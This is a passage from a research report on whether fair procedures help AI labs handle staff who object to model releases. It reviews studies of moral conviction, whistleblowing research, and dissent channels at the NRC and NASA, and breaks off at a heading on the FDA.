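Real controversies allow a different test, because researchers can ask people about an authority before those people know what it will decide. Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen did this with the case of Elián González, a five-year-old whom rescuers found floating off Florida after his mother drowned on the way from Cuba. His father in Cuba and his relatives in Miami fought over custody. After months of failed negotiation, federal agents seized him from the relatives' house in a predawn raid, and some weeks later he returned to Cuba with his father.

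Skitka and Mullen surveyed a random national sample several weeks before the raid, immediately after it, and on the day Elián left. In the first survey, they asked how fairly the authorities were handling the case and whether people had a moral conviction about how it should end. In the later surveys, they asked whether the procedure and the outcome were fair and whether people accepted the decision. According to Skitka and Houston's summary of the study, the strength of people's moral conviction was the best predictor of their answers to all three later questions. Adding people's pre-raid views of the procedure did not significantly improve the prediction.

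The timing of the first survey is a strength because, as the Swedish experiments show, people who dislike an outcome tend to rate the procedure lower, which makes their later opinions of it suspect. But the early survey missed the raid, the most important part of the procedure. Someone who had approved of patient negotiation could reasonably change their mind when armed agents arrived. The earlier opinions may therefore have predicted later reactions poorly partly because people had learned something new about how the authorities behaved.

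A US Supreme Court ruling offered a clearer test, because the Court's procedure did not change dramatically partway through. In 2006 the Court let Oregon keep its law allowing doctors to help terminally ill patients die. In a 2009 study, Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle measured people's moral conviction about assisted suicide and the Court's perceived legitimacy before the ruling. Afterwards they measured perceived legitimacy again, along with whether people accepted the ruling and how fair they thought its outcome was. Moral conviction predicted acceptance, perceived fairness and the change in perceived legitimacy, even after accounting for which outcome people preferred and how religious their conviction was. This suggests that a moral objection is more than a strong preference.

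Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2008) review this research and conclude that how legitimate people think an authority is after a decision depends partly on whether they think the outcome was morally right. This is the most worrying result for an authority that hopes to rely on its reputation. If some staff object to a single release, a lab could lose much of the reputation for careful review that it had built with them over years.

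Some people may withdraw their trust even before a decision is made. In a nationally representative survey of 727 Americans, those with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide were less willing to trust the Supreme Court to rule on it, while more religious people trusted it more. However, Skitka (2002) found that having a strong moral position on abortion, civil rights or immigration was unrelated to how fair people thought political institutions were, as long as the institutions posed no salient threat to that position. By analogy, a safety researcher may be content with the review process until it takes up a model they think is dangerous.

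### The dispute with Tyler

Tom Tyler, whose theory of legitimacy these studies challenge, disputed Skitka's interpretation. He and Jaime Napier re-examined the evidence in *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (2008) and argued that procedure still matters to people with strong moral convictions. Skitka and Mullen replied in the same journal issue with *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008). They defended their statistical approach and maintained that people's prior opinions of the procedure had "surprisingly little or no effect" on whether they accepted the decision.

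Findings about fairness depend heavily on when researchers ask about it. People asked after the decision have seen the whole procedure, including any raid, but those angry about losing may call it unfair simply because of the result. Researchers who use only these answers will therefore tend to find that fairness matters a great deal. Asking beforehand avoids this problem but can miss unfairness that occurs later in the procedure.

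Skitka and Mullen conceded that opinions of the procedure before a decision sometimes predict opinions of it afterwards, even among people with strong moral convictions. The later opinions therefore cannot be only a reaction to the outcome. This fits the murder trial experiment, where students who knew the truth still thought less of the investigation when the detective lied.

The surveys suggest that an authority's earlier reputation for fairness did little to protect it when people thought its decision was immoral. They cannot show that a better procedure would have made no difference, because everyone in the Elián survey was reacting to the same negotiations and the same raid. Tyler's side has trouble separating cause from effect. If people who accept a decision also call the procedure fair, the procedure may have led them to accept the decision, or they may call it fair because they found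 the result acceptable. Settling this takes an experiment that changes the procedure and also measures how strongly people feel about the issue.

*Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (Alam and Rai, 2025) reports one such experiment, on abortion, which supports Skitka. Participants in a national survey imagined that the Supreme Court had either upheld or overturned legal abortion, and the researchers varied whether people had been able to express their views to the Court. Voice made the Court seem more legitimate only to people whose moral convictions about abortion were weak. People with strong convictions judged the Court's legitimacy mainly by whether it had agreed with them. This is better evidence than the surveys for the claim that conviction blocks the effect of voice, although the ruling was imaginary and voice is only one part of a fair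 procedure.

### Newer tests

Alam and Rai tested whether a single punishment that people think is wrong makes them less willing to obey the authority in general. They told 528 online participants about a man the police had fined $1,000 and given 100 hours of community service for protesting peacefully with a megaphone. In one version he was protesting against government corruption, and in the other against laws that ban cruelty to animals. Participants who read about the corruption protest gave the police an average legitimacy score of 3.15 out of 7, compared with 4.50 among those who read the other version. They were also less willing to obey the police in future (4.78 against 5.49).

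In a later experiment, Alam and Rai also varied whether the police had a reputation for fair procedures. Only moral agreement with the protester predicted willingness to obey the law. The same held for participants with criminal records. This is a serious problem for Tyler's theory, though the participants were stating intentions about an invented police department. On average, even those who sided with the protester scored above the midpoint on willingness to obey.

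Alam and Rai's last experiment is also hard to reconcile with Skitka's account, because the pattern persisted for a minor moral issue that people were unlikely to feel strongly about. If weak moral preferences have a similar effect, strong conviction may be an extreme case of the ordinary preference for getting one's way that Esaiasson and colleagues measured.

Robinson and Evans (2025) tested the written explanation of a decision in *Does Procedural Fairness Impact Public Perception of Judicial Opinions?* Their experiments fairly closely resemble a lab sending a memo to dissenting staff. Participants watched a video of either a police chase that ended with officers running a driver off the road or an anti-abortion protest outside a clinic. They then read a judge's opinion for or against the authorities. Some opinions weighed both sides' arguments respectfully, while others were one-sided.

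The even-handed opinion made the judge seem somewhat fairer, but agreeing with the outcome had four times as large an effect in one experiment and ten times as large in the other. Even-handed reasoning did not make the courts seem more legitimate. One document may not be enough to do that, since Robinson and Evans measured support for courts as institutions, which people form over years. The small improvement in perceived fairness is still worth having, and answering an objection properly takes a lab little effort. But a well-written memo is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks its conclusion is wrong.

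A decision that offends people's moral convictions may also affect unrelated behaviour. In an experiment by Mullen and Nadler (2008), participants who read about a trial whose outcome went against their moral convictions were angrier and more likely to steal a pen they had borrowed. The theft was trivial, but the experiment measured actual behaviour, while most of these studies only asked people how they felt or what they would do.

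Together, the experiments provide strong evidence that when people care morally about an outcome, it matters more to them than the procedure. The evidence that procedure then stops mattering altogether is weaker, because it comes from small samples, hypothetical decisions and surveys that didn't vary the procedure.

### Would AI staff react in the same way?

The participants in these studies were mostly students, online volunteers and members of the public, reacting to decisions they had no part in. In the study closest to a workplace setting, which Mullen and Nadler list among the successful replications, students reacted to decisions by officials at their own university. The claims below about lab staff are inferences from how their situation differs from that of the study participants.

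The most important difference is probably that the students in the murder trial experiment could not be wrong about who had committed the crime, because the article told them. They had nothing to learn from even a perfect trial. A researcher who is sure that a model is dangerous may be mistaken, and a careful review might produce the test result that shows it. In August 2026 OpenAI could not tell for some weeks whether its Astra model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That uncertainty resembles the case in which the defendant's guilt was unclear, the only one in which the students gave weight to procedure. A good procedure should therefore have more effect on staff who are unsure of the facts than it had on most of Skitka's participants, partly because it would give them better reasons to agree.

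Lab staff also deal with the people who decide, often repeatedly, whereas someone reading about a court only observes. If people care about procedure because it shows whether an authority respects them, it should matter more to an employee whose own evidence is under discussion. Experience of making difficult decisions may also make procedure matter more. Tama et al. (2020) compared the American public with foreign policy elites, meaning people who make foreign policy or influence debate about it. Approval by other countries raised support for using military force more among elites than among the public, and elites who had made such decisions themselves valued it especially highly. Senior safety researchers may similarly give more weight to a second opinion from outside the company than an ordinary citizen would. The comparison is loose, since approval from allies can also bring practical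 help.

Other differences should weaken the effect. Some people join a lab because they are worried about dangerous AI, so their objection to a release may be central to how they see themselves. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, a 2025 paper, cites evidence that people think they would no longer be themselves if they gave up a moral belief, and that strong moral convictions are surprisingly resistant to social influence, which would include a sympathetic meeting with the chief executive. High stakes should also weaken the effect. Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments from Switzerland and the United States in which procedure had no effect on people's reactions when the issue was important to them, and few issues could matter more than a risk of mass death.

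Inside knowledge could make staff either more or less likely to accept a review as fair. Skitka and Houston expect people who think an outcome is immoral to search for flaws in the procedure that produced it, and a lab's own researchers are well placed to find them. They know which tests the company cut short and which evaluator was away. But they can also recognise good work, because they may be able to see the reviewers' questions and judge whether the reviewers understood the problem. A member of the public has to guess whether an expert panel read the evidence. Staff should therefore be more impressed than the public by real improvements to a review and less impressed by cosmetic ones.

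Staff also have to act on the decision. Someone who disagrees with a Supreme Court ruling can usually go on living as before, but an engineer may have to prepare the release they object to. A fair hearing does not remove their share of responsibility for its consequences.

Pay and shares make this harder to observe, because a release that a researcher thinks is wrong may also make them richer. None of these experiments tested decisions that people thought were wrong but benefited from financially. The money might make staff more willing to go along with a release, however the lab decided. It might also make them more suspicious, because the people who approve the release usually own more shares than other staff.

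## Does fair treatment keep concerns inside an organisation?

A researcher who does not accept a decision can keep quiet, take the objection to a manager or an internal hotline, or go to a regulator or a journalist. Both internal and external reports count as whistleblowing, in which an insider discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it.

Nearly all the evidence comes from cases of fraud, waste and other misconduct, where the whistleblower alleges that someone broke a rule. A researcher who thinks a release is too dangerous may have no broken rule to report, so the findings apply to AI labs only by analogy.

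### What people say they would do

Whistleblowers are hard to find, so many researchers ask people what they would do in an imagined case. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. They found that characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to people's intention to report than to whether they had reported. A policy that makes staff say they would speak up may therefore do much less to make them do so. People also overestimate their own courage. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, cite an experiment in which only 9.4 per cent of people blew the whistle when they had the chance.

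The studies behind the 2005 comparison differed in design, so some of the gap between intention and action may come from how researchers asked. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action?*, measured both in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their current company said whether they had reported it, and the rest said what they would do in an imagined case. In both groups, people who feared the consequences were less likely to report. People were more likely to report if their companies had measures such as a code of conduct, training or a compliance officer.

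Oelrich concludes that the same factors matter in real and imagined cases, but that people underestimate how much. Fear had a coefficient of −0.32 in real cases and −0.08 in imagined ones, and compliance measures had coefficients of 0.59 and 0.30. But people in real cases could answer only yes or no. Oelrich placed those answers at the ends of the five-point scale used for imagined cases, which tends to inflate the coefficients for real cases. When Oelrich analysed both groups' answers as yes or no, keeping only the firmest answers about imagined cases, the difference for fear almost disappeared (−0.40 against −0.35). The survey is therefore better evidence that fear and compliance measures matter than that people misjudge their importance.

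### Fair channels and fair employers

The most direct test of procedural fairness is an experiment with 447 internal auditors and management accountants, reported in *The influence of organizational justice on accountant whistleblowing* (Seifert, Sweeney and colleagues, 2010). The researchers varied how fair a company's whistleblowing procedures were, how fairly managers treated the person reporting, and how fair the outcome was. Participants judged how likely an accountant was to report internally that the company's financial statements were fraudulent. Each kind of fairness led them to rate internal reporting as more likely.

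In this research, a fair outcome meant that the wrongdoing stopped (Seifert's 2006 dissertation, *The influence of organizational justice on the perceived likelihood of whistle-blowing*). When some elements were fair and others unfair, participants thought reporting was more likely if the outcome was fair. A lab can copy the procedures and the courtesy, but it can't promise to stop whatever staff object to. Fraud ought to stop, but an objection to a release may be mistaken, and the lab may be right to go ahead.

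The accountants estimated what someone would do, whereas Dungan and colleagues studied what people said they had done, using a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees. About one in ten had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of these, 1,764 had reported it to someone able to act and 1,312 had told nobody. The researchers left out people who had told only friends, family or co-workers.

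Employees who thought their agency was fair were more likely to have reported. Each extra point on a five-point fairness scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.13. Overall, 57 per cent had reported, so one extra point would raise the share to about 60 per cent. Most of the questions behind the fairness score were about hiring and discrimination, so it measures fair treatment in general, not the fairness of any reporting channel.

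Two other results from the survey matter at least as much for labs. Concern for people outside the organisation had the strongest link with reporting, and each additional point went with 32% higher odds of reporting. Each additional point of doubt about whether the problem was serious enough, or the evidence good enough, went with 17% lower odds. Staff who object to a release will often have both, because the danger may be enormous and the evidence for it ambiguous. A lab that wants to hear from them should probably tell them that they don't need proof to raise a concern.

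### Loyalty

Employees who think their employer's procedures are fair tend to be more committed to the employer. That commitment could make them more willing to help it correct a mistake, or less willing to embarrass it.

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tested how loyalty affects whistleblowing. By fairness they meant a personal value, the belief that everyone deserves equal treatment, not the fairness of an employer's procedure. In one experiment, 142 online participants wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. They then rated how likely they were to report offences ranging from taking a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who argued for fairness averaged 4.98 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.47 for those who argued for loyalty.

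The gap was wide when the imagined offender was a family member (4.44 versus 3.56) and negligible when it was a stranger (5.48 versus 5.37). If this holds at work, loyalty should suppress complaints most in small, close teams, and many people at AI labs work in teams like that.

The researchers also asked 135 people to recall a real occasion when they could have reported someone they knew. Coders found that fairness played a part in the decisions of 44 of the 61 people who had reported, but only 4 of the 74 who had not. People may have changed their reasons afterwards. In a final experiment, participants could recommend barring another online worker for poor work, and those who had just written in favour of fairness were again more willing to do so (4.36 against 3.72). This was closer to real behaviour, but participants lost nothing by doing it.

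The federal survey had a similar result. Employees who worried more about seeming disloyal or harming their agency's reputation were less likely to have reported. Fair treatment could therefore discourage some reports by making people more attached to the colleagues they would get into trouble, though none of these studies measured this effect.

Loyalty can also be a reason to speak up. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between loyalty to a narrow group and loyalty to a wider group that includes it. A researcher may feel loyal both to the team preparing a release and to the company's stated mission of making AI safe. A lab that takes that mission seriously gives staff a reason to see an objection as loyal.

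### Fear and futility

Staff who keep quiet may fear punishment or think that speaking would achieve nothing. The second reason seems to be somewhat more common for everyday matters. In the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, 26 per cent of respondents said they had withheld problems or ideas because raising them seemed futile, and 20 per cent because they feared personal consequences. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes these figures from a Harvard Business Review article, which adds that futility was 1.8 times as common as fear in a large multinational company. But Detert, Burris and Harrison, management researchers who give very similar percentages, apply them to routine problems and suggestions for improvement, and staff have little to fear from raising something like a clumsy expenses system.

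For serious wrongdoing, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either fear or futility as the explanation. One of the three questions on Oelrich's fear scale was about whether people feared that nobody would investigate the case thoroughly, which is closer to futility. In the federal survey, fear of reprisal lowered people's stated willingness to report but had no significant relationship with whether they had reported. However, employees who attached more importance to confidentiality and protection reported less, so fear may still have played a part. A third of American workers fear negative consequences from reporting misconduct, according to Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a law firm's summary of a poll of more than 1,000 people.

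*Distinguishing voice and silence at work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a meta-analysis, found that speaking up and staying silent are only weakly related, with a correlation of −.15. People can do both because they have many things they could say. An engineer might raise ten small problems in a month and keep quiet about the one that would anger the chief executive. Employees' belief that they could make a difference was more closely related to how much they spoke up than to how much they held back, while the reverse was true of their belief that speaking was safe. *When is silence golden?*, another meta-analysis, found a similar division.

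Protection from retaliation and evidence that objections can change decisions therefore can't fully replace each other. If a lab never punishes anyone for objecting but also never changes a release, it should expect its staff to be fairly relaxed and to stop objecting. A lab that often acts on advice but once fired a prominent critic may receive plenty of suggestions and still not hear the most important warning.

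### Why few reports need not mean few problems

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal whistleblowing reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less for them.

*Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two researchers' CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an earlier version of the study, gives the size of the relationship. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in their use of the system, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses it more than five in six others do. The company that used it more had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years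 the differences grew to 6.9 and 20.4 per cent.

The number of reports depends on both how many problems a company has and what share of them staff report. Suppose one company has 100 problems, of which staff report 5 per cent, and another has 40, of which staff report half. The first company's hotline would receive 5 reports and the second's 20, so an executive who looked only at the hotlines would wrongly conclude that the first company had fewer problems.

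In a 2018 article published by NAVEX Global, a hotline provider, the researchers say compliance officers told them that many leadership teams had a goal of zero reports. This is a mistake, because a company can easily reach that goal by not telling employees that the hotline exists. The researchers also write in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower hotlines* that companies that used their systems less tended to have weaker governance, weaker internal controls and rapid growth. The leading AI labs have grown rapidly, so a lab shouldn't be much reassured by receiving few safety complaints.

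Stubben and Welch point out that if reports simply reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits, not fewer. This is a good argument against treating a busy hotline as a bad sign. But their study doesn't prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because well-managed companies might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Many of the reports also concerned matters like harassment or theft, which a company usually knows how to handle once it hears of them. When someone reports that a model might be too dangerous to release, people still have to argue about whether it is.

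The earlier version also looked at reports to regulators and found no relationship with how heavily a company used its internal hotline, so there was no sign that heavier use either encouraged or prevented outside complaints.

### Thirty people who blew the whistle

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined what happened to individual whistleblowers, to inform the design of a government whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. They researched each case in press interviews, news reports and academic sources, and they give a range where these sources left a fact unclear. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Fraud and safety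 violations were the most common kinds of wrongdoing.

At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation and half outside it, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to someone outside. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of them, most often through harassment (27 to 37 per cent) or unjust dismissal (20 to 30 per cent). At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 per cent but helped the careers of 17 to 30 per cent.

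| Motive | Whistleblowers who had it, at least |
|---|---|
| Moral concern | 26 of 30 |
| A grudge | 10 of 30 |
| Money | 8 of 30 |
| The prospect of protection or anonymity | 8 of 30 |
| Social status | 1 of 30 |

Many of the 30 whistleblowers had more than one motive. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. Only four of the 30 used a legal route that could have paid them, so money might be a stronger motive if it were available more often.

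The whistleblowers also had reasons to keep quiet. At least 14 faced social consequences, at least 13 feared retaliation, and at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they said. These counts are too close, and too many cases are unclear, to tell whether fear or a sense of futility was more common. Beri and Baker expect the social consequences to be severe in AI because the industry is close-knit.

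The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who succeeded in getting a problem noticed, so it cannot show how they differ from people who tried and failed or never tried. It favours famous cases, which probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. It is also small, and nearly three-quarters of the cases are American. Most importantly for whether concerns stay inside, the lists leave out most of the occasions when internal reporting worked, because a problem solved quietly by a manager rarely makes anyone a notable whistleblower.

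In the federal survey, about 80 per cent of whistleblowers used only internal channels, which included their agency's inspector general. Another 15 per cent reported both inside and outside, and 5 per cent went only outside. The survey did not record where those who did both reported first, so the share who went outside first could be anywhere from about 5 to 20 per cent. Even so, it would be a mistake to conclude from the 30 famous cases that half of all whistleblowers bypass their employer.

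### Who goes outside

The federal whistleblowers who thought their agency was fair were more likely to have stayed with internal channels. Each extra point of perceived fairness multiplied the odds of staying internal by 1.17, and each extra point on a measure of how well the agency had taught employees about whistleblowing multiplied them by 1.12. One more point of fairness would raise the share who stayed internal from 80 per cent to about 82 per cent.

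Even this modest figure may overstate the effect of fairness, because employees answered after the event. Someone who told a supervisor, got nowhere and then went to Congress has good reason to call the agency unfair.

Employees who cared more about people outside the organisation were more likely to report, but this moral concern had no significant relationship with whether they reported internally or externally. This should reassure a lab that sees its most principled critics as the most likely to leak. It also means that a dissenter who goes to a regulator may have the same motives as one who writes to the board.

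Fair treatment therefore seems to make people slightly more willing to speak and slightly more inclined to speak to their employer first. It is much less certain that it stops them from going outside later, because none of these researchers tracked what people did after a fair or unfair hearing. The indirect evidence suggests that the response to a report matters more than the courtesy of the hearing. Three-quarters of the federal employees who went outside had also reported inside, the famous whistleblowers took their concerns outside as their cases went on, and the accountants expected more internal reports where reporting stopped the wrongdoing. A lab that believes an objection is mistaken can't give the dissenter what they want, but it can explain why it disagrees. These studies did not test whether a good explanation is enough to keep someone from going to a regulator.

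## How has formal dissent worked where mistakes can kill?

A dissent channel is a formal route for staff to record disagreement, which the organisation must then answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), NASA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the State Department each have one. Staff at these four American public bodies have used the channels, or failed to, when they thought a decision could kill people.

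| Channel | Who may file | Who rules | Time allowed | Appeal | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, Differing Professional Opinion | Employees and contractors | A senior manager, usually after a panel of experts reports | 135 business days until March 2026, now 11 to 21 | Employees only, to the top staff official or the commissioners | Summaries, and the file if the dissenter asks and managers agree |
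| NASA, formal dissent | Anyone on the project | The next level of management above the dispute | No fixed limit | Up the chain to the head of the agency | Usually nothing |
| FDA, scientific dispute process | Scientific staff | The director of the centre concerned | No single limit | To the commissioner, whom a board advises | Disagreements over drugs it approves |
| State Department, Dissent Channel | American employees | The Policy Planning Staff replies for the Secretary of State | 30 to 60 working days | None | Officially nothing |

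### Objecting before and after a decision at the NRC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects America's nuclear plants. An employee who helped write or review a draft can refuse to concur with it, and managers answer the objection on a standard form. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor who disagrees can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO).

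Under the DPO procedure in the NRC's staff rules (2023), a dissenter normally talks to managers first, then explains in writing what is wrong with the agency's position, what could happen if it stays the same, and what to do instead. The dissenter may suggest members for a panel of experts who had no part in the disputed decision. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and gives reasons.

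Under the rules, staff must carry out work that follows from the ruling "even if they disagree", but they can still take a safety concern to the agency's inspector general, to Congress or to the Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers. The form for non-concurrences has a box that shows managers whether the reply persuaded the dissenter. On the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, a completed form about a planned reactor, the choices include concurring after all, accepting some changes while still objecting, and objecting as before.

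Timing is a weakness of both routes. The NRC's *DPO-2008-002* (2010) records that an employee submitted an objection on 16 October 2008. The panel took six months to report, the ruling came on 29 May 2009, and an appeal followed. The rules do not automatically suspend the disputed decision during that time, although senior managers can act at once on an immediate danger.

Some decisions would have taken full effect before a ruling on the dissent was due. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The plant's licence let the reactor run for 10 days with one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed DPOs against the approval. Under the 135-day target in the 2023 rules, which is about six months, the extra time would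 have expired long before a ruling on its safety was due.

In principle, an employee who refuses to concur with a draft objects early enough to stop it. But according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, a manager with a "compelling reason" could sign the document before anyone had finished evaluating the objection. Harrison recommended requiring the manager to consult the office that runs the process before signing.

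### What happened to NRC staff who objected

Staff rarely use either route. The NRC (2014) reported that they filed 28 DPOs between 2004 and 2014, of which the agency had decided 24. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and eight said they had been treated fairly and that the panel was independent and impartial. Seven thought the process had added value to the final decision, and six had received an award for speaking up.

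These are very good results for a procedure that invites people to contradict their employer. But the survey did not include anyone who had left in anger. The NRC also did not report how many of the 24 rulings favoured the dissenter, so it is unclear how many of the satisfied filers had lost.

People who had refused to concur with a draft were much less happy. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75 per cent of survey respondents said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter reported verbal abuse. Only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views before it decided. An NRC spokesman pointed out that the head of the risk analysis division had recently filed a non-concurrence and kept the job.

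One plausible reason for the difference is that a DPO goes to an independent panel, whereas a non-concurrence goes through the management chain that produced the draft, which may include the person who writes the dissenter's next appraisal. The samples are too small to test this. *Improving NRC's Internal Processes* (Solorio, 2014) gives a more favourable account of the non-concurrence survey. Solorio, who ran the branch responsible for the process, wrote that employees saw the process as a way to be heard and answered, although some users reported negative consequences or did not see their views in the final decision.

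The inspector general had already looked into the complaints about appraisals in 2010. In several cases the dissenter's score fell in the next rating period, but the inspector general could not establish that the objection was the cause. This finding appears in an internal study of reprisal, which the NRC released with some figures blacked out in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

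The study also collected surveys of the whole workforce, which show that fear of speaking up fell a great deal and then stopped falling. In 1994, 40 per cent of respondents thought the climate for filing a DPO was unfavourable, and some called it "suicidal to your career". The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015, with no significant change after 2009. In 2015, about 62 per cent were willing to use one of the two formal routes and about 15 per cent were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82 per cent gave fear of negative consequences as the reason, yet the study's organisers found only about five reports of reprisal in three years.

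They concluded that the data did not prove that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a "chilled work environment". In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, drew the opposite conclusion from the same study. He noted that the NRC's own definition requires only that several people *perceive* that managers discourage or punish dissent. Lochbaum is right by that definition, but the surveys cannot show how often managers really punished anyone, and his evidence from DPO filers is thin. The blacked-out page, which he obtained from a confidential source, shows that everyone who answered the 2016 survey reported a negative consequence, but there may have been only one respondent.

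*The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014*, by Lochbaum's group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, makes the same complaint about individual cases. It describes an analyst who spoke publicly about flooding risks at one plant and an inspector who filed several non-concurrences about earthquake risks at another. The agency investigated both repeatedly and never found wrongdoing, but their careers suffered. The group calls this harassment and intimidation. If colleagues saw it that way too, two such cases could discourage dissent more than six awards encouraged it.

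### Staff wanted better answers and managers wanted faster ones

Harrison's review gathered more than 400 concerns about the two routes from interviews, surveys and written comments. People who had filed objections mostly worried about whether the reviewers were independent and competent and whether the decision would be right. The managers who ruled on objections mostly worried about how much time the process took. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but didn't cover the other concerns, so speed was the only thing managers could easily measure and improve.

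Many of the senior managers and others Harrison interviewed agreed that the NRC would keep both dissent channels even if no objection ever changed a decision. They thought staff should have a formal way to express their views and receive a response. The agency could therefore consider the channels a success even if they had not made any reactor safer.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for handling a DPO from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, and for a non-concurrence from 59 to between 11 and 15, depending on how much the issue matters for safety. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff will work on a case full time instead of fitting it around other duties, and that the agency will not review an issue again once it has dealt with it. Two trial runs with non-concurrences took 7.5 days on average. Congress had told the agency to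 keep delays in proportion to the danger, and a presidential order had called for a more efficient NRC. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also urged that differing views not consume "disproportionate resources".

A dissenter could welcome this, since a ruling in three weeks can still affect a reactor that has permission to run for two months. Mike King, the agency's top staff official, says the reviews will be as thorough as before. But the 2008 panel needed six months, and a panel with a few days may have to rely on the analysis it is supposed to check. The new screening tool also matters a lot because it ranks each objection by its importance for safety, which is often what the dissenter and the agency disagree about.

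### Columbia and the engineers who asked for photographs

Eighty-two seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit its left wing. Engineers who studied film of the launch could not tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph it in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures. Managers stopped the effort after they failed to find anyone with a formal "requirement" for the pictures. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

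Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the engineers, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek pictures wrong and close to irresponsible. Rocha showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, later explaining that engineers were not supposed to bypass their superiors. Rocha could have spoken at plenty of meetings, but NASA had no route that made objecting to a manager a normal part of the job.

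The board also found that managers had reversed the burden of proof. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe before anyone would help them get the photographs they needed to prove it. A courteous hearing would not have solved this problem. The photographs might not have saved the crew, although a later analysis found that a rescue by another shuttle was possible but very risky.

The board recommended a technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA eventually gave engineering, safety and health staff a line of authority separate from the managers who run each project. It also wrote a formal dissent procedure. Anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can ask for a review, and both sides then write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. They take this document to the next level of management, and the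 dissenter can appeal all the way to the NASA administrator. Staff may also record that they disagree but will support the decision.

In 2006 two of the most senior people in this system, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor, recommended that the shuttle Discovery not fly until engineers had redesigned parts of its tank that could still shed foam. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They still thought the vehicle was at risk, but they did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. That plan addressed the part of their objection that concerned people's lives. Discovery returned safely.

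### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. On the way, several of its thrusters failed and helium leaked from its propulsion system. Over the summer, Boeing argued that tests showed the capsule could bring the crew home, but many NASA engineers thought nobody understood the thruster problem well enough to predict what would happen. On 24 August, NASA decided to return Starliner empty. It landed safely two weeks later, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

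NASA acted because it lacked a convincing case that Starliner was safe, and it did not require the engineers to prove that the spacecraft would fail. With Columbia, the burden of proof was reversed. Separate engineering and safety authorities probably helped, because their leaders had a formal say in the decision and were not responsible for Boeing's schedule. But the cautious choice was much easier than it often is, because another company's spacecraft was available and the crew could wait on the station.

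In February 2026, NASA published an inquiry that was much more critical of how people had reached the decision. It put the flight in the agency's most serious category of mishap, which managers had not done at the time, and criticised leadership as well as hardware. Arguments about how to bring the crew home had become heated and unprofessional. NASA's dissenters got the result they wanted, but many participants found the process unpleasant. The NRC's DPO filers praised their process, and the NRC would have scored higher than NASA in a survey of how fairly people felt treated, but it is unclear whether the NRC's process changed anything.

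### An appeal that went to the top of the FDA

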